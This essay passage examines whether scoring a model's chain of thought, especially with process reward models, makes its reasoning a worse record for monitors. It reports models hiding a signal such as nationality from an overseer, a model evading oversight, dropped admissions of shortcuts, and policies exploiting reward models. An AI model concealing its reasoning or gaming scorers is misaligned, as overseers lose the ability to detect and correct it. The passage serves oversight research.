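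Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough to preserve it as a record. The technology news site TNW (2026) reported that when GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The cause is not public. An accident in one of the loan experiments in *MONA* points the same way. Farquhar and colleagues reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, so mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model still hid it, so a penalty can't explain the hiding in that experiment. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The reward for correct decisions was enough to make the hidden signal useful.

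### Wrong steps and suspicious thoughts

A PRM for mathematics penalizes errors such as a dropped minus sign, which is probably less dangerous than penalizing a plan to cheat. The simplest way to avoid a penalty for a wrong calculation is to calculate correctly, whereas a model can avoid a penalty for writing "I'll make the tests trivial" by just omitting the sentence. On hard problems, a model also needs its written steps to work out the answer, so it can't easily replace them with text written only for the scorer.

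Penalizing unjustified steps could teach a model to hide the shortcuts that process supervision is supposed to discourage. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a model had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It got stuck, wrote that it would recall a known fact, added "I've seen this" and then briefly justified the remembered answer. Those remarks reveal how the model reached its answer. If a PRM marks them as unjustified, the model has an incentive to drop them and present the justification as a derivation. The same guess would then look like sound reasoning to both the PRM and a human reader.

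Scoring can also discourage a model from recording its doubts and failed attempts, which show a reader how it reached its answer. A scorer that accepts exploration and penalizes only false claims would reduce this problem.

Defenders of process supervision can reply that an answer check does not guarantee an honest account of the model's reasoning either, since it rewards a lucky guess backed by a false derivation. A PRM that recognized the false derivation would correct this. This reply depends on the PRM being hard to exploit, and policies have learned to exploit PRMs in many experiments.

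Developers could avoid part of the conflict by scoring something other than the chain of thought. MONA's overseer can judge an agent's actions without reading its private reasoning, although the models in Farquhar and colleagues' tests had no private reasoning. In mathematics, a scorer could read only the finished solution, much as DeepSeek applied its helpfulness model only to the summary after R1's reasoning. The scorer would then give detailed feedback on the solution's steps but not on the exploration that produced them, which makes up most of a reasoning model's work. The same network writes both texts, so a model that learns to polish its solutions might also start polishing its private reasoning.

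The experiments that trained policies on PRMs mostly measured accuracy, length and repetition, so they don't show whether scoring steps for correctness makes the reasoning a worse record of how the model reached its answer. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one on checked answers alone and one with step scores added, and compare how often a monitor catches each copy taking a shortcut. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company already evaluates, during training, how well monitors can detect unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions, so at least one developer has the tools for this comparison.
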